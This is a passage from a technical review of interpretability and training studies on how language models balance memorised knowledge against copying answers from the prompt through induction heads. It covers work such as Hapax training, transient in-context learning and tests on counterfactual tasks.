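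Longer gaps also help, even without more distinct lengths. Lengths 10 to 15 give a ratio of 0.20, because no single length dominates the sum as much as 3 does in the range from 3 to 8. But longer sequences take more compute. If compute grows with the square of the gap length and $R$ must not exceed $1/N$, the mixture that needs the least compute uses lengths 1 to $N$, each with a frequency proportional to its length. With three triggers, lengths 1, 2 and 3 make up 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of the sequences.

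The proof applies to a much simplified, one-layer model. The model receives the previous token's identity as part of its input, so it does not have to learn a previous-token head, and each of its two matrices gets only one training update. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way. More varied gaps again led to more correct answers on unfamiliar sequences and fewer shortcut errors, although the change was more gradual.

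With the positional shortcut, the model takes the answer from the prompt, as an induction head would, but uses a memorised location to find it. This makes it different from both recall and induction. A model that does well on familiar prompts and badly on unfamiliar ones may therefore have no stored answers.

### Memorised labels and labels from the prompt

To compare memory with in-context learning, researchers need a task that a model can solve either way. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. A training sequence shows eight labelled images, then a ninth that the model has to label. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorise it (in-weights learning). In "bursty" sequences, the character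 to be labelled also appears three times among the eight examples, so the model can copy the label from the prompt instead.

Chan and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. For in-context learning, they used characters that the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random in each sequence. For in-weights learning, they used familiar characters that did not appear among the examples.

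Changes to the data that improved one ability mostly weakened the other. Models learned better from the prompt, and memorised less, when more of the training sequences were bursty. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect because each character appeared less often. Greater variation between drawings of the same character also had this effect, because it made the labels harder to memorise. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, did not develop in-context learning when trained on the same data.

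In these experiments, all characters were equally common. Words are not, and their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the item of rank $r$ has probability

$$p(r) \propto r^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, which is about right for many languages, the most common item appears ten times as often as the tenth and a thousand times as often as the thousandth. When Chan and colleagues used this distribution, a single model memorised the ten most common characters and could also learn new characters from the prompt. It had not memorised the rare characters, and neither had models trained with any other value of $\alpha$.

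This is close to the division of labour the hypothesis describes, and it arose from the training data alone. But in each test the model had only one source for the answer, so the tests show which abilities it has but not which one it uses when both would work. If the prompt contains a common character with its label, the model could still copy the label instead of recalling it.

### Learning from the prompt can fade

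Chan and colleagues trained their models for about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained theirs for up to 50 million. All of the training sequences in the later study were bursty, so a model could always find the label in the prompt. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, kept falling throughout, so it would not have revealed that in-context learning had disappeared.

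Making the model deeper did not prevent this decline. Using more characters slowed it, and drawing them from a Zipf distribution with $\alpha = 1$ delayed it. With $\alpha = 2$, in-context learning never appeared, presumably because a few very common characters made memorising too easy.

Penalising large weights seemed to stop the decline completely, but the model memorised little or nothing. The penalty also helped when applied only to the feed-forward layers or only to the network that processes the images, but not when applied only to attention. This fits the evidence that feed-forward layers hold much of the stored knowledge. If memorising there becomes harder, the model keeps relying on its prompt.

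A model could therefore answer the same familiar prompt by copying at one stage of training and from memory at a later one, after it has seen each character many more times. On this evidence, the truth of the third prediction, that models answer familiar prompts by recall, depends on how long training lasted as well as on what was in the data.

### The same heads in both strategies

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in a model small enough to take apart, with two attention layers of eight heads and no feed-forward layers. Each prompt contained only two labelled images and the image to be labelled. They used four tests. Suppose that in training, character X always had the label 24 and Y always had 25:

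| What the test measures | Examples in the prompt | Image to label | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the prompt alone | X is 0, Y is 1 | X | 0 |
| Use of memory alone | V is 31, W is 32 | X | 24 |
| Use of memory to choose a label from the prompt | V is 24, W is 32 | X | 24 |
| Which source wins | X is 25, Y is 24 | X | 25 from the prompt, 24 from memory |

The last test is a conflict prompt, like the false claim that London is the capital of Poland. Early in training, the model answered 25. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it could use both strategies, and it gradually answered 24 more often. By the end, it always answered 24.

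However, the final strategy combined recall with copying. The model barely exceeded chance when the right label was missing from the prompt, but it was nearly always right when the label was there, even next to the wrong character. It had memorised which label belongs to X, but could produce that label only by copying it from the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

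The same second-layer heads did the copying in both phases, and only the first-layer heads changed roles. At first, they were previous-token heads and formed an ordinary induction circuit with the second layer. Later, at each label, they attended to the label itself, and the second-layer heads matched the image to be labelled with its memorised label.

To confirm this, the researchers took versions of the model from many points in training and replaced the second layer in each with the second layer from the end of training. All but the earliest versions behaved as they had before. When the researchers instead froze the first layer partway through training, the model's strategy stopped changing.

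This makes ablation hard to interpret. Removing the second-layer heads would disable both strategies, because the first layer contributes almost nothing directly to the output. The result would not show whether the model had been relying on memory or on the prompt. The heads would also probably have high prefix-matching scores early in training and low ones later, although they do similar work.

This model ended up combining stored knowledge with copying on the prompts it had been trained on. Under the hypothesis, it should do this only on unfamiliar prompts.

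The two strategies also helped each other to develop. When Singh and colleagues assigned the labels at random in every sequence, which made memorising useless, the model struggled to learn from the prompt. When they gave it a finished second layer from the earlier experiment, it learned quickly. In-context learning appeared more easily when memorising also worked, but it appeared only if the memory strategy had not yet fully formed.

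They summarised the interaction in a small mathematical model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The model learns the vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the starred versions are their correct values. The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer, $a$ for the first layer's role in using the prompt, and $d$ for the first layer's role in using memory. Learning $a$ shrinks the first bracket, but never below $\mu$, so only learning $d$ can bring the loss to zero. The last term increases the loss if the model keeps both $a$ and $d$. In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ only 20, so the model learns $a$ first. As it slowly learns $d$, $a$ falls back to zero.

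If $\mu$ were zero, using the prompt would be as good as using memory in the long run, and $a$ would persist. Singh and colleagues reasoned that the prompt was at a disadvantage because the example and the image to be labelled were different drawings of the same character. When they used the same drawing for both, in-context learning persisted in both the small model and a 12-layer one.

This result is encouraging for language models, because a repeated token in a text is exactly the same token. Singh and colleagues also saw the decline in their 2023 study when they used token vectors from Llama models instead of images. But they grouped those tokens into classes of five similar ones, so the match between the example and the query was again imperfect.

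### Tokens the model has never seen

A pretrained model has learned vectors even for the characters in `#$`. A token that never occurred in training has only its random initial vector. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) defines structural in-context learning as a model's ability to complete a task even after the vector of at least one token is replaced with a random one. Ordinary, or conditional, in-context learning requires only that the model can complete the task with tokens it knows.

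They first looked for this ability in the MultiBERTs, a set of language models that fill in missing words, with versions available from many stages of training. In "The dog is happy", a model can identify "dog" as a noun either because it has memorised the word or from the word's position in the sentence. If "dog" and "happy" have random vectors, only position helps. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish nouns from adjectives using the model's internal vectors. On random words, its accuracy rose sharply early in training and then fell to chance. They found a similar decline in Pythia-1.4B.

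This result may be partly due to the classifier, which was trained on real words and may not detect the same information in a random one. A second experiment avoids this problem by scoring the model's own output. Anand and colleagues trained a small model on short artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, nearly all of which were always nouns or always adjectives. The model had to determine whether a given token was a noun or an adjective, then output tokens from the sentence in a pattern that depended on the answer. Its performance on never-seen tokens again peaked early and collapsed, even though it could often still use the context for familiar tokens.

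Anand and colleagues also put known nouns where adjectives belong and known adjectives where nouns belong, as in "The happy is dog". When some words were much more common than others in training, the model tended to treat common words as the part of speech it had memorised and rare words as the part of speech their position implied. This is some of the best support for the fourth prediction, that unfamiliarity decides which mechanism a model uses. Position indicates a word's role equally clearly whether the word is common or rare, so the need to consult the prompt cannot explain the difference. But the study did not identify the heads involved, so the result does not show that the model uses induction heads for the rare words.

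With a very uneven distribution ($\alpha = 1.5$), the model memorised the common tokens and failed on the rare ones. Its overall accuracy still looked good because rare tokens hardly affect the average.

A model can keep its ability to handle new tokens if training makes memorising them unreliable. In active forgetting, a method from earlier work on adding languages to a model, the researchers reset all the token vectors to random values every 1,000 steps. The model then handled never-seen tokens almost perfectly, but it no longer relied on memory even for common ones. When the researchers stopped the resets partway through training, which they call temporary forgetting, the model could still handle new tokens and also memorised the common ones. The penalty on large weights that had preserved ordinary in-context learning did not preserve the ability to handle new tokens.

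A milder version also worked on a pretrained model. Anand and colleagues trained GPT-2 large for another 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors at each step and restoring the original vectors afterwards. The model became much better at syllogisms containing a token it had never seen. The same amount of ordinary training did not help.

Temporary forgetting, a change to the training procedure, produced a model that behaves almost exactly as the hypothesis describes, using memory for common items and the prompt for rare or new ones. Ordinary training produced a weaker version of this behaviour that failed on the least familiar tokens, where copying should matter most.

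### Why a model memorises less when the prompt is enough

With the usual loss, training pushes up the right answer's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that answer. If the model can find the answer in the prompt and gives it a probability of 0.98, $1-p$ is 0.02. If it can only guess between two answers, $1-p$ is 0.5, so the push is 25 times as large. A model that already copies well should therefore memorise less from the same example.

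Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, tested this idea with a task from psychology. Each coloured animal has a position on a five-by-five grid, with the colour determining one coordinate and the animal the other. If blue means column 3 and alligator means row 2, the blue alligator belongs at (3, 2). The model gets nine of the 25 combinations as examples. The researchers first trained transformers on 12,000 such tasks, each with its own assignment of colours and animals, until the models could solve new ones from the examples alone. They then gave the models a new task and let the weights change as well.

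During this further training, they randomly blocked attention to some of the examples in the prompt. The more they blocked, the worse the model did on new combinations and the more errors it made along the way. But it also did better on the practised combinations when they later removed the examples, because it had stored more in its weights.

Russin and colleagues also rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that colour and animal each affected both coordinates. The models made more errors on this version. They could not work it out from the examples and memorised the answers instead. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also solved the ordinary version from the prompt, but did much worse on the rotated one. The researchers did not train these two models further, so the trade-off between flexibility and memory remains untested in them.

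This trade-off seems to conflict with the decline in in-context learning, where models came to rely on memory although the prompt always contained the answer. Training length may explain the difference. A small error still changes the model slightly at each step, and these changes can add up to a large one over tens of millions of steps. In the mathematical model, $\mu$ keeps the loss from reaching zero, so the small changes continue.

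If pretraining works in the same way, a model's weights should mainly store information that was not already nearby in its training texts. The capital of Hungary often appears in a text that has not mentioned it before, so the model has to memorise it. When Anna gives someone a basketball, that person's name nearly always appears earlier in the story, so the model can copy it. Both prompts are familiar, but only the first would lead the model to memorise an answer. This is a reason to think that the mechanism a model uses depends on whether it needs to copy the answer, rather than on whether the prompt is unfamiliar.

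### From small models to large ones

Natural language has most of the properties that encouraged both kinds of learning in these experiments. Words cluster within a text, their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, and many of them are rare. It is therefore reasonable to expect pretraining to produce a model that memorises common facts and copies from the prompt those it has not memorised. The earlier finding that models give the real capital more often for frequently mentioned countries fits this expectation.

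These studies show that training data can create such a division of labour, but not that Llama-3-8B or any other pretrained model has it. The small models learned a single task in which each item had one label, and the two sources of an answer were easy to separate. A large model learns many tasks and has thousands of heads, and its feed-forward layers can store facts without displacing its copying heads. In the 2023 study, wider models lost in-context learning more slowly, which suggests that competition between the two strategies weakens as capacity grows.

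Depending on the data and the length of training, the small models copied everything, memorised everything, used a shortcut, or relied on memory to choose what to copy. All of these can give perfect answers on familiar prompts. Researchers could find out which one a large model uses by running the plain and symbolised tasks on versions of Pythia saved during training, and removing the induction heads from each version. If the hypothesis is right, the model should depend less on these heads for plain prompts as it memorises more, but should still need them for symbolised prompts. A more direct approach is to change how much copying a model learns while it trains on natural text.

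## Pretraining language models with more or less copying

Induction heads appear suddenly during ordinary language model training, at about the same time as a sharp drop in loss. Olsson and colleagues cited this timing as part of their evidence that the heads are a main source of in-context learning. If they are right, a model that never learns to copy well should also be bad at learning new tasks from examples. Ablating the heads after training is a poor test, because the rest of the model developed alongside them and may rely on them. Some researchers have therefore pretrained models on natural text while varying how much the models learn to copy.

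### Training that ignores repeated text

Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, introduced a training method called Hapax, which removes the reward for copying. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error at every token. Hapax leaves out the error at any token that completes a pair of tokens from earlier in the same stretch of text. The model still reads these tokens, but it learns nothing from trying to predict them. If each word is one token, the rule works like this:

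| Word | Anna | fed | the | red | fox | and | the | red | fox | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the error count? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The second "the" counts because "and the" is a new pair. Sahin and colleagues always count the first token of a repeated sequence, since an induction head could not have predicted it. The second "red" and "fox" complete pairs that already occurred, so they don't count. "Slept" does count, and an induction head would wrongly promote "and", the word that followed the first "fox". The rule therefore penalises copying as well as making it useless, because wherever the error counts, the token that followed the earlier match is the wrong answer.

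The researchers trained a standard model and a Hapax model, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The Hapax model's training ignored 31.7% of the positions. By the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the standard model's. In the standard model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the Hapax model. These counts understate the difference, because six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the Hapax model lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the standard model.

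### Tasks with and without the answer in the prompt

Sahin and colleagues tested the models on two kinds of task, with five examples in each prompt. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the question, as when the model has to pick the fruit from a list of words. In an abstractive task, such as giving a country's capital or a word's plural, the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the question.

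The Hapax model scored lower than the standard model on 23 of 28 extractive tasks, higher on one, and about the same on the other four. It correctly named the first of five listed words 17.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the standard model, and correctly found a person's name in a sentence 19.9% of the time, compared with 72.0%. These prompts use ordinary words, so the lower scores fit the idea that models need induction heads when they have to copy the answer, and count against the fourth prediction, that unfamiliarity decides which mechanism a model uses.

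The results on abstractive tasks were very different. The table shows the average percentage accuracy on 34 of these tasks and includes a later pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Examples in the prompt | Standard, 1B | Hapax, 1B | Standard, 2.8B | Hapax, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 20.6 | 19.5 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| None with the right answer | 15.1 | 22.1 | 18.4 | 30.3 |

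The second row is there because some abstractive tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. A model can then score well by copying a label without understanding the question. The smaller standard model seems to have done this when judging whether a text is positive or negative. It scored 64.6% with random examples and 2.7% when no example had the right label.

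However, leaving the right answer out of the examples also gives the Hapax model an unfair advantage, because it was trained not to repeat whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. If all five examples are labelled "negative", this training favours "positive", which is always the right answer in this setup, so the model can answer correctly with little use of the text. This would explain why the larger Hapax model scored 28.8% on this task with random examples and 86.7% with the right label left out. The seven-point lead on the 34 tasks at one billion parameters therefore probably exaggerates Hapax's advantage.

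A fairer comparison uses tasks whose answers rarely recur, where leaving out the right answer changes almost nothing. On four tasks about word forms and meanings, such as plurals and antonyms, the smaller Hapax model averaged 39.8% with random examples and the standard model 30.3%. On capitals, Hapax scored 42.3% and the standard model 29.6%. It is unclear why Hapax did better, though the standard model may sometimes copy a wrong answer from the examples. Hapax's poor copying did not stop it from learning which task the examples showed or from recalling the answer.

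The Hapax model also developed two kinds of attention heads that could do this work. Its function-vector heads mattered more for its performance on abstractive tasks than the heads with high prefix-matching scores. It also developed concept induction heads, which Feucht and colleagues had found important for translation, about as strongly as the standard model did.

The results also show that the common measure Yin and Steinhardt used, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, mostly reflects how well a model copies. This difference grew suddenly in the standard model, while in the Hapax model later tokens became harder to predict than earlier ones. But when Sahin and colleagues measured it only on tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden change disappeared and the two models did not differ significantly.

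### Limits of the Hapax comparison

Hapax gives the model almost a third fewer predictions to learn from, which could change it in ways unrelated to copying. As a control, Sahin and colleagues trained another model with the same share of predictions left out at random. After 5,000 steps, its loss on new text was 2.70, close to the standard model's 2.67 and far below the Hapax model's 3.76, so fewer predictions alone cannot explain the gap in loss. But the control ran for only a quarter of the full 19,900 steps, so it does not show how random masking would have affected the final task scores.

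The main comparison also used only one random seed, the number that sets a model's initial weights. Sahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of models with other seeds, on different hardware and with a different number format. The Hapax models again had only one or two heads with scores above 0.8, compared with eight or nine in the standard models. Abstractive accuracy began to rise after roughly 3,000 steps in both types of model.

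A stricter version of Hapax also ignored tokens that only resemble a copied one, such as "National" with and without a space in front. This removed 52.5% of positions and lowered accuracy at repeating random tokens by 89%. This time, abstractive accuracy fell too, from the standard model's 20.6% to 10.9% with random examples, and from 15.1% to 12.8% with the right answer left out. Sahin and colleagues attribute this to the loss of useful training signal, which is plausible because the rule treats many similar tokens as copies. But perhaps the ordinary Hapax model could learn from examples partly because it could still copy to some extent.

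### Patterns that are not exact repeats

Natural text contains other patterns from which a model could learn to use examples. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for pairs of phrases in the same text that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". They trained a model for one step on the first phrase and measured how much better it then predicted the last token of the second. If $w$ are the weights before that step and $w'$ the weights after it, the strength of the pair is

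$$\alpha = \log p(x \mid c;\, w') - \log p(x \mid c;\, w),$$

where $x$ is the last token of the second phrase and $c$ the text before it. If the step raises the probability of "2013" from 0.02 to 0.04, for example, $\alpha$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

They then replaced the last token of the second phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. The models' accuracy at learning tasks from examples fell by 51%, compared with 2% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Accuracy still fell when they excluded exact repetitions from the pairs.

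Hapax leaves most patterns of this kind in place. "In 2013" does not repeat "in 2015", so the model is still trained to predict "2013". This may be how Hapax models learn to follow examples. However, the 51% is weak evidence of how a model would do if its training only ignored these pairs, because random replacements train the model to predict that the pattern will break.

### Adding copied strings to the training text

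The opposite approach is to add more copying to the training text. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) inserted strings of 20 random tokens, each followed by a copy. The copy was in the same order in one version of the training text and in reverse in another, while in a third a coin flip decided the order. At first, a string and its copy came before about half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

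They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and a billion parameters. At each size, all versions used the same amount of computation, so the strings replaced some natural text. None of the versions did much to discourage ordinary copying. The reversed strings were meant to teach models to copy backwards, but the models barely learned this and still developed ordinary induction heads.

At the two smaller sizes, the strings increased the number of heads with an induction pattern from 3 to 5 and from 7 to 8 in the best-performing version. At a billion parameters, the model trained with the strings had 6 such heads, while the model trained only on natural text had 12. Sabry and Belz write that the strings "reliably" increase induction-head activity, but these counts support that only for the smaller models.

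More copying in the training text did not make the models better at learning from examples. On standard tests, the versions scored about the same at every size. On 19 simpler tasks with ten examples each, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. It also predicted new natural text better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 14.1, compared with 14.9 for the others.

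Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring head or heads in each layer. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on the 19 tasks for the billion-parameter models.

| Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −19.5 | −4.0 | −15.5 |
| With repeated strings | −14.5 | −2.6 | −11.9 |
| With reversed strings | −12.9 | +0.7 | −13.6 |
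| With both | −8.7 | −4.0 | −4.7 |

They conclude that training can give a model induction heads without making it depend on them. The 130-million-parameter models are better evidence for this than the billion-parameter ones. The small model trained with repeated strings had more induction heads than the one trained on natural text, but removing them reduced its accuracy by only 4.9%, compared with 22.6% for the natural-text model. In the billion-parameter models, the removed set included a head from every layer, even layers with no induction heads. The larger model trained with repeated strings had fewer induction heads to remove, which could explain its smaller drop in accuracy even if no other heads compensated. The measurements are also noisy. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17%.

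Still, the results suggest that a model's reliance on its induction heads can vary with its training data, as it does with how the model is built.

Other artificial data can be more useful. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models briefly on material such as balanced brackets before moving to ordinary text. Training on brackets raised accuracy at finding information in a long text from 10% to 98%. Larger models needed only 55% as much web text to reach the same loss, with artificial data making up at most 0.3% of the total. Brackets may have helped more because matching them requires a model to keep track of which ones are still open, while repeating a string does not. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

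### A separate component for copying

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component that copies tokens from the prompt directly to the output. Like an attention head, it assigns weights to earlier positions. It then uses these weights as probabilities for the tokens at those positions. The model's final probability for a token $v$ is

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v),$$

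where $p_{\text{LM}}$ comes from the ordinary output layer and $p_{\text{copy}}(v)$ is the total weight on earlier occurrences of $v$. The model sets $\lambda$ at each step. Suppose that after "Anna gave a basketball to", the output layer gives "Matthew" a probability of 0.3, the copying component gives it 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The final probability is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. The researchers never label which tokens the model should copy, so it learns when to do so from the usual loss.

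They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the component, and gave them a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. On sequences of 128 tokens, the models with the component had 4 attention heads with an induction score above 0.3, while the standard models had 13 to 15. Yet the models with the component were better at copying. With full attention, the model with the component predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. The standard model got worse as the sequences grew, and at 2,048 tokens its loss was 13.8, higher than the 10.8 it would have got by treating every token as equally likely.

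The component also helped with other tasks, but better copying may not be the main reason. After further training on instructions, the full-attention model scored 33.1% on GSM8K with the component and 28.9% without it. Godey and Artzi found that the ordinary output layer blocks most of the training signal from reaching the rest of the model, and that the copying component provides a second route. When they blocked this route but left the component in place, most of the benefit disappeared. The models with the component also became better at predicting tokens they did not copy.

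### Copying without the usual heads

Before settling on Hapax, Sahin and colleagues tried more direct ways to prevent induction heads from forming. Penalising the attention pattern lowered prefix-matching scores, but the model could still copy random tokens because it had learned to read the information from a position next to the usual one. Resetting the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3 left a model with 160 million parameters with three times as many induction heads as normal. Natural text seems to reward copying so strongly that models learn to copy despite such measures, unless the reward itself is removed.

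Induction heads are therefore only one way for a model to copy, so the hypothesis is worded too narrowly when it names them in particular. If researchers removed the four induction heads from a copy-paste model, it could probably still copy `#$` with its separate component. That would contradict the first prediction, that removing induction heads harms performance on unfamiliar prompts more than on familiar ones, but not the broader idea that unfamiliar prompts require copying. The separate component may work like an induction head, by finding an earlier match and pointing to the token that followed it, but a count of attention heads would not include it.

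None of these three studies tested its models on symbolised prompts. The closest test was by Sabry and Belz, who shuffled the answers among the examples. This had no effect on the smallest models but lowered the accuracy of the larger ones, with or without added strings. But the labels were still ordinary words, and the models had to give the true answer despite the misleading examples.

The Hapax models, whose weights are public, would be useful for such a test, but the original classification task would be unfair to them. In `celery is !%, lettuce is`, the right answer repeats the pair "is" and `!%`, which Hapax trains a model to avoid. The version with ordinary labels has the same problem, because "is plant" also repeats. Putting a different word before each label would avoid this. If the Hapax model then matched the standard model on ordinary labels but did much worse on symbols, that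 would support the first prediction without the need to remove any heads.

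## How well models do on familiar and altered versions of a task

Outside researchers cannot remove attention heads from a model like GPT-4 because its weights are secret, but they can compare its answers on a familiar task and an altered version of it. If models answer familiar prompts by recall, an alteration that makes recall useless should lower accuracy. In 2023, such alterations usually did lower accuracy, often by a lot. Newer models have closed some of these gaps in accuracy, but researchers cannot tell which mechanism a model used from whether there is a gap.

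### Addition in unusual number bases

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks, each with a default version and at least one altered version that follows the same procedure under different rules. In the best-known task, models add two-digit numbers in base 10 or another base. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 25+16 is 42 instead of 41. To check that a model understood the base, the researchers also asked it for the next number after a given one. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy.

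| Task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Addition | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Addition, told to think step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| The same, with 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10. Accuracy therefore tracked how often people use a base more closely than its similarity to base 10. Guitar chords showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 found the right finger positions for 47.5% of chords in standard tuning, 22.5% in the most popular alternative tuning, and between 1.7% and 18.3% in four rarer ones.

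Accuracy also dropped sharply on other tasks. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of Python programs, but only 24.8% when list positions were numbered from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares.

These results suggest that GPT-4 relied partly on procedures specific to the usual rules. They provide little evidence about induction heads, because a base-9 question doesn't contain an answer to copy. GPT-4 may have used the worked examples, though. In Gemma-2, function-induction heads apply a correction demonstrated by examples in the prompt. GPT-4 may have similar heads, but only OpenAI could look for them.

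Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the altered versions may be harder, since base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 are longer on average. Later models seem to have overcome the problem. In a different test of number bases, *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem, whatever the base.

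### Labels with the wrong meaning or none

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, altered the labels in classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Each prompt had 16 examples per label. In one version, they swapped the labels, so that every positive review in the examples was marked "negative" and every negative review "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%.

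With swapped labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the prompt. The original GPT-3 models scored no lower than chance, and smaller models often barely changed their answers. Further training on instructions made Google's PaLM models less likely to follow swapped labels. The versions without this training scored as low as 31%, while the instruction-trained ones never fell clearly below 50%.

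Larger models therefore followed the prompt more, whereas they tended to follow it less in the conflict prompts about capital cities. The amount of evidence in the prompt may explain the difference, since one false sentence about Poland could be a mistake, but 32 consistent examples look like a deliberate rule. Even so, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with the default ones.

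Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar", as Crosbie and Shutova later did. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did about as well as guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter model did much better. So a small model's failure with arbitrary labels may reflect a general weakness at learning from examples.

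### Family relations without their names

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, removed the meaning from logic problems about family trees. A typical rule was that if Lisa is Alice's sister and Alice is Bob's mother, then Lisa is Bob's aunt. In the symbolised version, "sister", "mother" and "aunt" became symbols such as "r1" and "r2". GPT-4's best-known results, as percentages, were:

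| Task | Ordinary words | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a relation follows from the facts and rules | 91.1 | 67.6 |
| Working out a rule from the facts | 53.9 | 8.9 |
| Finding the facts and rule that explain a relation | 69.2 | 44.2 |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first task, so the symbols removed more than half of the model's advantage over chance. Replacing people's names with symbols made little difference.

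When the researchers deleted the rules from the version in ordinary words, GPT-4 scored 90.4%, compared with 90.0% on the same problems with the rules. GPT-4 had already learned what an aunt is, so it didn't need the rule in the prompt. When the relation was called "r2", only the prompt contained the rule, which helps explain the drop. This is good evidence for the third prediction, that models answer familiar prompts by recall, although the model recalled a general rule here and still had to take the facts about Lisa, Alice and Bob from the prompt.

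The same study also tested ChatGPT on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems built from sentences such as "The squirrel needs the dog". The words are ordinary, but stored knowledge doesn't help solve the problems. Replacing the nouns and adjectives with codes like "e26" did not lower ChatGPT's score on the simplest problems, which was 69.0% with words and 69.1% with codes. When told to reason step by step, it did slightly better with the codes.

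So symbols hurt performance only when they hid something useful that the model knew. This is evidence against the fourth prediction, that unfamiliarity decides which mechanism a model uses, and for the alternative, that the choice depends on whether the model has to take the answer from the prompt. The evidence is not decisive, because codes like "e26" are less strange than `#$`, and Tang, Zheng and colleagues noticed that models struggled with random strings such as "lnqgv" in the family problems. ChatGPT was also already weak at ProofWriter, which left less room for a drop.

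### School maths with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each. The variants replace names, objects and numbers with other ordinary ones, not with arbitrary symbols as the title might suggest. This makes them much more familiar than the GSM8K-rand problems used in the ablation experiment. The study also lengthened the problems by adding two conditions, and added irrelevant remarks to some. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of the 25 models tested.

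| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average", which doesn't affect the total. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b still subtracted those five. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data, where similar remarks usually require a subtraction.

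The second column of results is the best test of recall, and the drops there are small. A model that had only memorised the answers to the original problems would fail almost completely once the numbers changed. Gemma2-9b-it still solved 79.1% of those variants, so it must have worked out most of its answers from the new numbers. Changing only the names made even less difference.

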